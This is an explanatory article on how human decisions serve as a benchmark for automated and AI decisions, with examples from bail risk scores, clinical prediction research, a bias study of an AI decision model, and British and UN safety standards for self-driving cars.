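# Human decision-making as a benchmark for automated and AI decisions

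## What it means to judge a machine's decisions against a person's

Human decision-making is a benchmark for automated decisions whenever someone judges a machine by whether it does a job better or worse than people do. Courts make this comparison for scores that estimate which defendants will return for trial, welfare agencies for software that sorts claims, and transport regulators for self-driving cars. The machine may be anything from a points formula that fits on one sheet of paper to a large language model. The comparison is harder than it looks because people on different sides of it often use the same words for different things.

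Bail is a useful first case. When police in the United States charge someone with a crime, a judge decides whether that person goes home until trial, goes home on conditions, or waits in jail. In many American courts, the judge has a risk score to consult. A prominent one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a fixed points formula that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 past cases. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, which helps courts adopt the PSA, the formula uses nine factors covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. From these it estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court, to face a new arrest, or to face one for a violent crime.

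Suppose police have charged a 24-year-old man with theft. He missed a court date two years ago and will lose his job if he spends a week in jail. The score includes his age, charge and record but not his job, though the judge may well hear about it.

Whether the score does better than the judge depends partly on how we weigh failures against needless detentions. Suppose a hundred such defendants come to court. The judge releases eighty, and twelve of them fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. A rule based on the score releases only sixty of those eighty, and six fail. The failure rate falls from 15% to 10%, but the rule also jails twenty more people, fourteen of whom would have done nothing wrong. Better prediction cannot settle whether avoiding six failures is worth fourteen needless detentions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk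 scores in criminal courts, call the choice of a risk threshold normative rather than empirical. They add that judges differ on it, since strict judges would rather jail some harmless people than release a dangerous one, while lenient judges prefer the opposite risk.

### Four roles for people

The "human" in these comparisons can have any of four roles: the rival whose performance researchers compare with the machine's, the source of the answers they use to score both, the overseer who checks the machine's output and can depart from it, or the authority who decides what the machine is for.

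In a bail court, the tool is compared with the judge, who usually oversees it too, since APPR's guide leaves the final decision with the judge in every case. Authority is more widely divided. State law sets the grounds for detention, and local officials write the Release Conditions Matrix, a table that suggests conditions for people whom the court releases. The PSA itself recommends neither release nor detention. The outcomes used to check decisions come from court and police records, which are also produced by people. Many crimes go unreported, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the number on file depends partly on how much a district spends on policing. They put more trust in records of missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

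Someone fit for one of these roles may be unfit for another. A judge who predicts missed court dates less accurately than a formula is a weak rival to it, but may still be a good overseer if the judge is good at noticing what the formula leaves out, such as that the defendant was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing. Conversely, someone who decides well alone may decide badly after seeing a machine's output. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people often perform badly when they review such output. Authority does not depend on forecasting skill. Legislators decide how much risk the public should bear because voters elected them to do so.

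Competent people fail most unexpectedly when they supply the answers used to score a machine. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had mental health experts rate an AI's replies. On how the replies handled boundaries, one expert gave 92% of them a score of 2, while a colleague spread ratings over 3, 4 and 5. They disagreed because they held different clinical convictions about what an AI must disclaim, not because they had misread the instructions. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of them remarked. The study found their ratings too unreliable for consequential assessment, though it covered a single panel and calls for replication. Nothing in the result suggests that any of these experts treats patients badly. Their own decisions may be an excellent standard to compare a machine's against, even if they can't supply the answers for scoring it.

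### Benchmark, baseline and reference standard

A benchmark is a level of performance used to judge a decision-maker, though machine-learning researchers also use the word for a set of test tasks. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task as the machine. Evaluators choose whether to set the benchmark at, above or below the human baseline.

For a sound human baseline, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people and machines the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools. For tests of general ability, it proposes sampling adults who represent the population and have at least finished upper secondary school. Their scores form a distribution, in which a machine might fall at the median or the 99th percentile. "Human-level" therefore has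 no meaning until someone specifies the group of people and the point in the distribution. Researchers have often skipped this step. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) mentions an explicit comparison of neural networks with human accuracy on handwritten digits as early as 1991, and calls the field's measurement of human accuracy since then "rather casual".

A reference standard is the set of answers that scorers treat as correct. The term comes from medicine, where *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The checklist reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error, and most reference standards don't meet that bar. In bail decisions, some of the answers are missing, because nobody can observe whether a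 jailed defendant would have come back to court. This is known as the problem of selective labels.

When the same people supply both the baseline and the reference standard, a machine can at best match them. If doctors' past diagnoses count as the correct answers, for example, a machine that disagrees with the doctors is wrong by definition. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, warns that a model can look accurate because it reproduces historical clinical bias instead of detecting disease.

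In law, people may disagree about what the correct answer is. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an experiment by the law professor Eric Posner and collaborators in which human judges considered a war crimes case. The defendant's good or bad character slightly swayed the judges, while AI models applied the law regardless of sympathy. Whether the models did better or worse than the judges depends on whether the right answer is to apply the rule strictly or to leave room for mercy, and further testing can't settle that.

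### Bias and noise

Bias here means error that leans in one direction on average, though psychologists also use the word for the mental habits that cause such error. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that should be treated alike. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book *Noise*, picture teams shooting at a target. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's scatter all around it. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, the scatter is just as plain, but nobody can tell which tight cluster is on the mark. Noise, unlike bias, can therefore be measured without a reference standard.

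In practice, this means giving the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and comparing their answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described such an exercise with insurance underwriters to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Executives had expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%.

A short formula joins the two kinds of error:

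mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose five years is the right sentence for a certain crime. Half the judges in a court give four years and the other half give twelve. The average sentence is eight years, so the bias is 3. Every sentence is four years from that average, so the noise (the standard deviation) is 4. The formula gives 9 + 16 = 25. Working directly from the errors gives the same figure. The errors are −1 and +7 years, their squares are 1 and 49, and the mean of the squares is 25. The two methods always agree because each error is the bias plus that judge's distance from the average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the distances above and below the average cancel out.

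By this measure, removing the noise in the example helps more than removing the bias. If every judge gave eight years, the error would fall to 9, whereas if the average were five years but the spread stayed the same, it would be 16. Not everyone will accept that a court where all defendants serve three years too many is the better one. The formula treats a year too many and a year too few as equally bad and gives large errors very heavy weight, and both of these are value judgements.

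Machines can be both biased and noisy. A fixed formula such as the PSA gives the same output for the same inputs every time, so it doesn't have this kind of noise, though it can be biased in every case. But Burnell and colleagues note that generative AI can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task. Not all variation counts as noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants film reviewers to be identical, and American judges resisted sentencing guidelines because they felt that their own sense of justice was the proper measure. Calling the variation between judges noise assumes that they should agree.

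### What a neutral standard would require

People who ask whether human judgement is a neutral standard may mean several things, one of which is whether it favours no party. That is hard to achieve in bail decisions. A standard that counts only the crimes of released defendants gives no weight to people jailed needlessly, and any threshold divides the errors between defendants and the public. Perhaps the most one can ask is that whoever sets the threshold states this division openly.

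Another requirement is that the standard not vary with who applies it. Unaided bail decisions don't meet this requirement because, as Kahneman and colleagues note, the outcome depends partly on which judge hears the case.

The reference standard should also be independent of what it is used to measure. Bossuyt and colleagues ask every study to report whether those who read the test knew the reference results, and whether those who set the reference knew the test results. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study that lacked this independence. It compared commercial AI software with eleven veterinary radiologists on fifty sets of X-rays of dogs and cats, and found the software almost as good as the best of them. But the "correct" reading of each finding was the majority opinion of the radiologists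 and the software together. Joslyn and colleagues rightly call this circular. The same problem affects the radiologists' results, since their opinions also helped to define the correct reading.

A standard can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A formula that is harsher on one group than the facts warrant is unfair, even though it gives the same result whoever applies it. Experts can remove the variation between their ratings by talking until they agree, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* warns that the ratings may then measure group conformity instead of independent professional judgement.

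### Three questions about the same machine

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to conflate when they argue about risk scores. They write Y for what the defendant actually does. The machine's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U covers things the judge notices but nobody recorded, such as remorse, and ε covers cues that ought not to matter, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. The judge's decision, D, may also reflect aims unrelated to prediction, such as retribution and deterrence.

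Predictive validity is how close f(X) comes to Y, without any comparison to human decisions. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of it. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a formula that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns of this kind of mistake, in which evaluators confuse a metric with the quality they set out to assess. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen person who had the predicted outcome, such as reoffending, above a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

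Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's AI-versus-Human question compares the algorithm's prediction, f(X), with the judge's unaided prediction. This comparison calls for a human baseline, which is hard to establish because researchers can observe what a judge decided but not what the judge predicted. The AI-plus-Human question compares the decisions a judge makes with the score to those the same judge makes without it.

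Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A score can predict fairly well and still do no better than judges. It can also predict better than judges but change nothing if they ignore it. In principle, a score that predicts worse than the judge could still help by supplying a fact that the judge tends to underweight. For this reason, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which reports a randomised trial of a bail score, treats the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone as three separate decision-makers.

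People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what a machine should have to match. Some compare it with the people it would replace. For Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the question is whether human or digital algorithms will work better. Others want more than ordinary human performance. The *Statement of safety principles* section of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) requires ministers to aim for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Solove and Matsumi hold a third view, that automating decisions about people's lives changes the nature of those decisions, so comparing accuracy leaves out part of what a human decision is worth.

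## The view that machines should be compared with the people they would replace

Coglianese and Lai write about government, where officials decide every day who gets a benefit or which factory to inspect. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, their short statement of the case in The Regulatory Review, defines an algorithm as a series of steps that leads to a result, such as a recipe or a court's procedure. By that definition government already runs on algorithms, some in officials' heads and some in the rules by which agencies and legislatures reach joint decisions. Critics fear that software will be complex, opaque, biased and unaccountable, but Coglianese and Lai reply that human algorithms already are, arguably to a greater degree. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese argues that the choice is between digital algorithms and human ones, not between algorithms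 and "a Platonic ideal".

The charge sheet against the human ones is long. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, list six kinds of individual failing:

- limits of memory and alertness, which get worse with tiredness and age
- attention to a striking signal at the expense of the system that produced it
- a dislike of losses that outweighs the liking for equal gains
- distorted estimates of probability, either from hindsight or because some dangers come to mind more easily
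- a preference for information that confirms existing beliefs
- racial and gender bias

Groups have further faults, such as groupthink, in which people keep doubts to themselves because they want consensus, and social loafing, in which people work less hard because others share the task.

The most relevant evidence that Coglianese and Lai cite concerns routine, repeated decisions that a machine might take over. It includes research showing that criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race, and that the outcomes of disability claims vary with the official who handles them. They also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which are less relevant because they resulted from one-off decisions, with no stock of similar cases for a machine to learn from. Coglianese and Lai don't claim that AI would have prevented either event.

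They also attach conditions to their conclusion. An agency needs money and expertise, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of data on repeated events, and data that fit the people the system will be used to judge. A large dataset can help match DNA from a crime scene to a suspect, but no dataset will show whether a particular defendant drove a red Corvette through a particular junction on 23 July. Where the conditions hold, officials should ask whether the machine, even if it is imperfect, would do the task better than the status quo and have better effects on the people it deals with and on everyone else.

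### Sunstein's version and its reservations

Cass Sunstein, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote *Noise*, reaches a similar conclusion from the psychology of judgement. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms remove noise, and so the unequal treatment of like cases, and that they can also reduce bias because they rely on statistical predictors where people rely on mental shortcuts. The main example in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, is bail, where research by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that judges give too much weight to the current charge. Sunstein calls this "Current Offense Bias" and adds that nobody would have known of it without comparing the judges with an algorithm.

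Sunstein is more cautious than this summary suggests. Algorithms can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs or the outcomes they predict reflect it. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Sunstein grants that the best tenth of judges beat the algorithm in bail research by Angelova and colleagues, apparently because they have information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks. The usual gain from using a formula is also modest. In the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. Those five points may save many lives across a large population, but we can infer little from them about any one person.

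Some outcomes may be impossible for any forecaster to predict. Sunstein describes an experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 48 unknown songs to about 14,000 visitors to a website. Half chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest joined one of eight groups and could see how often their group had downloaded each song. A few very good and very bad songs ended up roughly where one would expect. But most could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on what the first few listeners happened to pick, so knowing everything about the songs would not have helped to predict how they would do.

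The Fragile Families Challenge is more relevant to public policy. It gave 160 teams detailed records of children's families from birth to age nine and asked them to predict outcomes at age fifteen. For single events, such as whether the child's main carer had been laid off, the best methods did only slightly better than chance. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. A machine's predictions might well be more accurate than a social worker's here and still be too inaccurate to act on.

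### The argument in premises

The shared argument can be set out as three premises.

1. Each case will get some decision whether or not the agency adopts the machine.
2. If the agency rejects the machine, the present human process carries on.
3. The agency ought to use whichever process does better overall.

The agency should therefore adopt the machine if it does better overall than the present human process. Readers who doubt this might consider the reverse case in Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire set in a world where algorithms have always made the decisions and someone now proposes letting humans make them. The humans contradict one another, favour their own kind and can't reliably explain their decisions, so the satire recommends holding them back until they meet basic principles. Anyone who would reject the machine for a fault in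 our world, and humans for the same fault in the satire's, is favouring whichever was already in use.

### The record from clinical psychology

The best evidence that machines often do better than people predates modern AI by decades. It comes from research comparing two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone weighs the facts in their head or discusses them with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a formula, table or computer program combines them. In either case, the facts may be human impressions. One early formula for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy used thirty ratings, including a psychiatrist's view of whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)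 Prediction Procedures*, report the results for five grades of outcome. Over all 343 patients, these work out to about 81% correct for the formula and 45% for the psychiatric staff, even though the staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their own forecasts look more accurate.

A comparison from 1928 may be the earliest. The sociologist Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, favoured each man. Three prison psychiatrists, who made their own forecasts, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for every man.

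In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method did at least as well in all of them, after correcting one study that Meehl had at first scored for the clinicians. Grove later led a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 136 studies. A method won a study if it was ahead by at least roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By Grove and Meehl's count, formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8 and 64 were ties. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* reports 63 wins for formulas, 65 ties and 8 losses, a difference of one study. The full write-up, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%.

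The studies all dealt with health or human behaviour, including medical and psychiatric diagnosis, the course of an illness, the results of treatment, success in training or at work, adjustment to prison or the army, parole violations, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. The people making the forecasts ranged from novices to medical specialists, and experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula. In most of the studies, the people had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The eight studies in which clinicians did better than the formula had no obvious feature in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a kind of task best left to people.

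This is strong evidence that people are poor at combining facts consistently, but weaker evidence that machines are much more accurate. Nearly half the studies were ties, and a gap like Sunstein's, 73% against 68%, would count as a tie. Grove and Meehl credit the ties to the formula because formulas are usually cheaper, which is a fair argument about cost but doesn't show that formulas are more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies in mental health, also found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

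The record is also limited in scope. Most of the formulas were simple tallies and regressions, so their success doesn't show that a large neural network would do as well. Behavioral Scientist points out that most of the contests took place in stable conditions, where the past is a good guide, and leaves open who would win when conditions change. The studies scored predictions, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, and have no bearing on what sentence an offender deserves.

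### Whether the only alternative is the present process

A decision usually has to be made, whether by people or by a formula. In reply to colleagues who say they use both methods, Grove and Meehl give the example of a dental school applicant. If the formula predicts that the applicant will do well and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. It has to choose one forecast, so it helps to know which method is more often right.

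Still, an agency sometimes has options besides choosing between a person and a machine. It can put off a decision while it gathers more facts, or stop basing the decision on a forecast. If nobody can predict which carers will lose their jobs, a welfare office might offer help to everyone who asks instead of looking for the best predictor. Automation can also create decisions that no one made before. An office that used to review a claim only when something changed might start scoring every claimant every month because scoring costs little. The machine then can't be compared with a human process, because none existed, and the alternative is to leave people alone.

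The claim that rejecting the machine means keeping the present human process is easier to attack, because agencies can hire more staff, train them, give them checklists or have two people decide each case. Coglianese and Lai say that a chatbot may be far better than making people wait for hours on the telephone, but a properly staffed telephone line might be better than both. They also mention that the US tax authority, which in 2022 faced a backlog of as many as 35 million returns, was trying to clear it by hiring up to 10,000 people. If the benchmark is the existing service, a machine can pass more easily the worse an agency has let that service become.

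Coglianese and Lai reply that training and supervising staff can be costly, ineffective or both, and that one common system may be easier to correct than a large workforce. The evidence on prediction gives them some support, since neither experience nor years of schooling improved the clinicians' predictions much. Cost also supports their argument, as Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient at a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

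But a clerk using a formula is hardly an example of AI replacing people. Behavioral Scientist calls the mechanical use of simple rules a third option, beside unaided judgement and complex models. It cites nine radiologists who contradicted themselves about a fifth of the time when they judged the same stomach ulcers twice. It also reports that models built from an expert's past decisions typically outperform the expert, because they apply the expert's rules the same way every time. A published points table that any claimant can check could give an agency much of the benefit that Sunstein promises. A new machine should then be compared with the best process the agency could run for the same money, which may be much better than its current one.

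### Errors that repeat

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, it may make them in a more troublesome pattern. Suppose that each official in a benefits office wrongly decides 10% of cases, and that a machine wrongly decides 8%. If three officials judge each case independently and the majority decides, the decision is wrong only when at least two of them err. The chance of that is

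3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Running a fixed formula three times leaves its error rate at 8%, because it gets the same cases wrong each time. A claimant whom it wrongly turns down in one town will also be turned down in the next.

Independent errors by officials show up as noise, which a manager can detect by giving two officials the same file. This check would not reveal a mistake that a machine repeats, because the machine would give the same answer both times.

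The contrast is real, but the example overstates it by assuming that officials err independently. The case against human judgement rests largely on errors that people share. If most officials distrust the same sort of claimant, a panel of three will distrust that claimant too. Most claimants see only one official anyway, so the 10% figure is the one that matters to them. Coglianese and Lai's point about correction also matters more here, since an agency can fix a fault in a common system everywhere at once, provided somebody discovers it. The objection is therefore less a reason to keep the officials than to test the machine on many kinds of case and let claimants appeal to something other than the same machine.

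A study from autumn 2026 shows how hard such faults can be to find. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave a series of classic psychological tests to Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices, scores and probabilities for other software to act on. They collected 41,500 responses, and on many of the tests Jev avoided well-known human mistakes.

Jev gave the right answer every time to nine short puzzles that tempt people into an obvious wrong answer. In all 2,000 responses, it declined to put money into a bad project, whether or not the story mentioned money already spent. When researchers describe the same choice in terms of losses instead of gains, the share of people who prefer the certain option falls from 72% to 22%, while the share of Jev's responses that preferred it fell from 100% to 97%. Asked to suggest an opening price for a car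 buyer, Jev gave nearly the same figure whatever the buyer's name implied about race or sex. The one clear racial difference was about $12, on a scale spanning $2,145, and it favoured Black customers.

The researchers gave Jev a shoplifting case to sentence and mentioned the sum of two dice. Its average sentence was 0.3 months longer when the sum was 9 than when it was 3. In an earlier experiment, the difference was about 2.5 months for legal professionals who threw dice. Jev therefore looks like an improvement on this test, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Jev had to choose from a scale of three to nine months.

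The order of the options also affected Jev's choices. In one task, Jev could pick a programme that removed one risk entirely or an equally costly one that prevented more harm overall. It chose the more effective programme in 99.6% of responses when that option came second and 65.6% when it came first. Sunstein's claim that algorithms eliminate noise therefore needs qualifying, since two offices that listed the same options in a different order could get different answers. Mills (2023) had already challenged the claim in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, arguing that measurement errors get into the data and that some systems don't give the same output twice.

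People often judge that a person is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all. This is impossible, because everyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Jev answered a well-known version of this problem correctly in all 500 responses, but it got a reworded version wrong in all 500 and gave the wrong answer an average probability of more than 97%. Software that sent a human only the answers Jev was unsure of would have missed these errors.

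Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote thirty more problems of this kind and collected another 15,000 responses, 54% of which were wrong. Jev got nine of the problems wrong every time and eleven right every time.

The study did not test people on the reworded problems, so none of this shows that Jev is worse than people. It does show that a machine can appear better than people on familiar tests but fail consistently on a slight variation. An agency that wants to know whether the human or the automated process does better has to compare them on its own cases, and Coglianese and Lai do ask agencies to validate a system before relying on it.

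### Better for whom

Replacing people with a machine can improve decisions overall while making them worse for some of those affected. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, 800 from one group and 200 from another. The machine could make fewer wrong decisions in total than the people it replaced, but more among the 200.

| | Larger group (800) | Smaller group (200) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
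| Officials | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Machine | 40 (5%) | 30 (15%) | 70 (7%) |

The machine makes thirty fewer mistakes, but members of the smaller group are 50 percent more likely to suffer one. This can easily happen when a system learns from data that includes very few people from that group.

Coglianese and Lai recognize this problem and tell agencies to ask whether some users suffer disproportionately. They also accept that someone has to decide which effects matter most. A postal service might accept a few more missorted letters to save a lot of money, but nobody should accept more errors to save money when looking for safety risks on an oil rig. They also note that a machine can treat one group worse than another but still better than people did. If the machine's error rate for the smaller group were 8%, for instance, that group would still fare worse than the larger one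 but better than it did under the officials. Someone who compares the machine with what it replaces will welcome the change, but it will not satisfy those who think the state owes both groups equal accuracy.

That reply doesn't justify using the machine in the table, which leaves the smaller group worse off than before. An agency could refuse any system that raises the error rate for an identifiable group, and it could write that condition into the specification, since designers have to state a machine's goals precisely. But if no available machine meets the condition and the agency keeps its officials, forty more people in the larger group will get a wrong decision.

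## The view that machines should meet a higher standard than ordinary people

A benchmark based on the people a machine would replace includes their misconduct. The average driver's crash rate, for example, is raised by people who drink, speed or text at the wheel, all of which the law punishes. That makes the average easier for a self-driving car to match. Those who want a higher standard find it odd that the state should prosecute motorists for such driving and then let a manufacturer benefit from it.

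Engineers can also build machines without some human weaknesses. The British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that automated vehicles don't get tired, distracted or drunk, and that their sensors may detect hazards sooner than a person would. If an automated vehicle still crashes as often as the average human driver, when that average includes drunk drivers, it must be worse than sober drivers at something else.

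A bar set at the average therefore accepts harm that better driving would avoid. Take a town where careful drivers cover 80% of the miles and have 2 crashes per million miles, while careless drivers cover the rest and have 17. The average rate is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 17 = 5

A machine with 4 crashes per million miles is 20% safer than the average driver but twice as dangerous as a careful one. Over a million miles, replacing careless drivers with the machine would cut crashes from 17 to 4, while replacing careful drivers would raise them from 2 to 4. A robotaxi company whose cars replaced careful taxi drivers could therefore make the roads more dangerous, even if its cars crashed less often than the average driver.

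According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* summary of responses (2026), some people who answered an earlier call for evidence warned that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations and might fail to detect when they had misinterpreted one.

### The Law Commissions' three standards

Self-driving cars are a good test of this view because Britain has written a human benchmark for them into law. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles. Before reporting in January 2022, they consulted on three standards:

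- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

To apply the average-driver standard, an evaluator divides human crashes by human miles and checks that the machine's rate is lower. A machine can pass even if it sometimes makes a blunder that no sensible driver would make, provided it does well enough the rest of the time.

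The "competent and careful" standard describes conduct. If a child runs into the road, the test is whether a competent and careful driver would have slowed down earlier. Such a driver may still make mistakes and occasionally crash.

A fault accident is one for which the driver is to blame. A car would meet the no-fault standard if another driver hit it from behind at a red light, but not if it scraped a parked van. Taken literally, this is the strictest standard on the list, because it allows no crashes that are the machine's fault.

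All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. Some thought all three standards were too low. The commissions therefore recommended that legislation require ministers to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed a "competent and careful" standard, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

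Lawyers already knew the phrase "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes careful and competent driving as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. A motorist who falls below it commits careless driving, and one who falls far below it may be guilty of dangerous driving. By using the same words for machines, Parliament held them to the legal standard for motorists, which many motorists do not meet. The road safety body PACTS (2024) said that this "sets a high bar".

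The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also gives ministers a second aim, that automated vehicles should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. In the town above, a machine with 2 crashes per million miles would not increase the number of crashes, whichever drivers it replaced, unless cheap robotaxis led people to travel more. Neither aim requires perfection. Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard".

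### How good is a careful and competent driver?

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to judge whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The Act would let them demand more than careful and competent driving, but the draft requires vehicles only to match that standard.

Officials argue that careful and competent driving is already better than average driving, since the average includes people who are distracted, drunk or otherwise impaired. They found no definition of a higher standard and no agreed way to measure one. When they asked what a higher standard would involve, many answers described behaviour that other respondents expected of any careful and competent driver. A planned United Nations regulation also uses the careful and competent standard, so a stricter British rule would give manufacturers extra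 requirements to meet. Officials expect this would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits.

The draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and dealing safely with pedestrians and emergency services. Officials decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British deployments will be too small for some years to show whether a vehicle meets it. Police collision records are also unreliable in some areas, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road.

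The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible, but a car could do well in every hazard perception test and still fail in a situation that no examiner thought to include.

It is also unclear how good this imagined driver is. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) draws on six workshops held in Leicester, in Stirling and around Acle in Norfolk. Many drivers in the workshops thought that most people already drive carefully and competently, but many non-drivers said they felt unsafe on the roads. Participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. The researchers went further and recommended criteria that would match "only the standard of the very best drivers".

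The Dutch vehicle authority also sets a high standard for automated lane-keeping systems, defining a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to enter training as a driving examiner. "Careful and competent" could therefore mean most drivers, those somewhat above average or a small elite, and the same car might pass under one reading and fail under another.

### Objections, and where the rules stand

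In the 2025 call for evidence, which drew 80 responses, a number of respondents told the Department for Transport that careful and competent driving was too low a standard. They said it was undemanding even for people, and that adopting it suggested the government accepted the current number of deaths and serious injuries. Some thought machines with superior sensing should do better, and one suggestion was that they be ten times safer than human drivers. Others compared cars with trains and aircraft, which the public expects to meet much stricter safety standards.

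Some respondents objected instead that "careful and competent" is vague. They argued that courts have never set an absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, so case law can't supply one for careful and competent driving. A higher standard would not resolve this objection, because "better than careful and competent" is at least as vague.

The trade body ITS UK took a similar position in response to the June 2026 consultation. Its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), dated 10 September, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The consultation closed that month, and as of early December the government does not appear to have announced a final text. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement.

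In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree common rules for vehicles, voted for a UN regulation on automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver. CTV News reports that the vote was unanimous among participating parties to a 1958 vehicle agreement. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has some of the same members.

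Under the 1958 agreement, the parties could still block the regulation after the vote. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified them that it would become binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) objected. The regulation was therefore still a draft in early December 2026, due to take effect at the end of January 2027.

Even then, manufacturers may have considerable freedom to decide what the standard means. In May 2026, Britain proposed that guidance on the regulation should let each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). One manufacturer might compare its software with data on a chosen group of drivers, while another might list behaviours and test for them. A later draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that no single approach is presumed better.

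China's rules for autonomous vehicles, which take effect in July 2027, require automated systems to match the safety of human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The article does not specify which human drivers are the benchmark.

### Measuring the average driver

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, but both are hard to count in the same way for the average driver and for a machine.

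The best independent attempt comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and 81% fewer crashes that caused injury. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in the period studied, while people drove about 222 billion in the same places.

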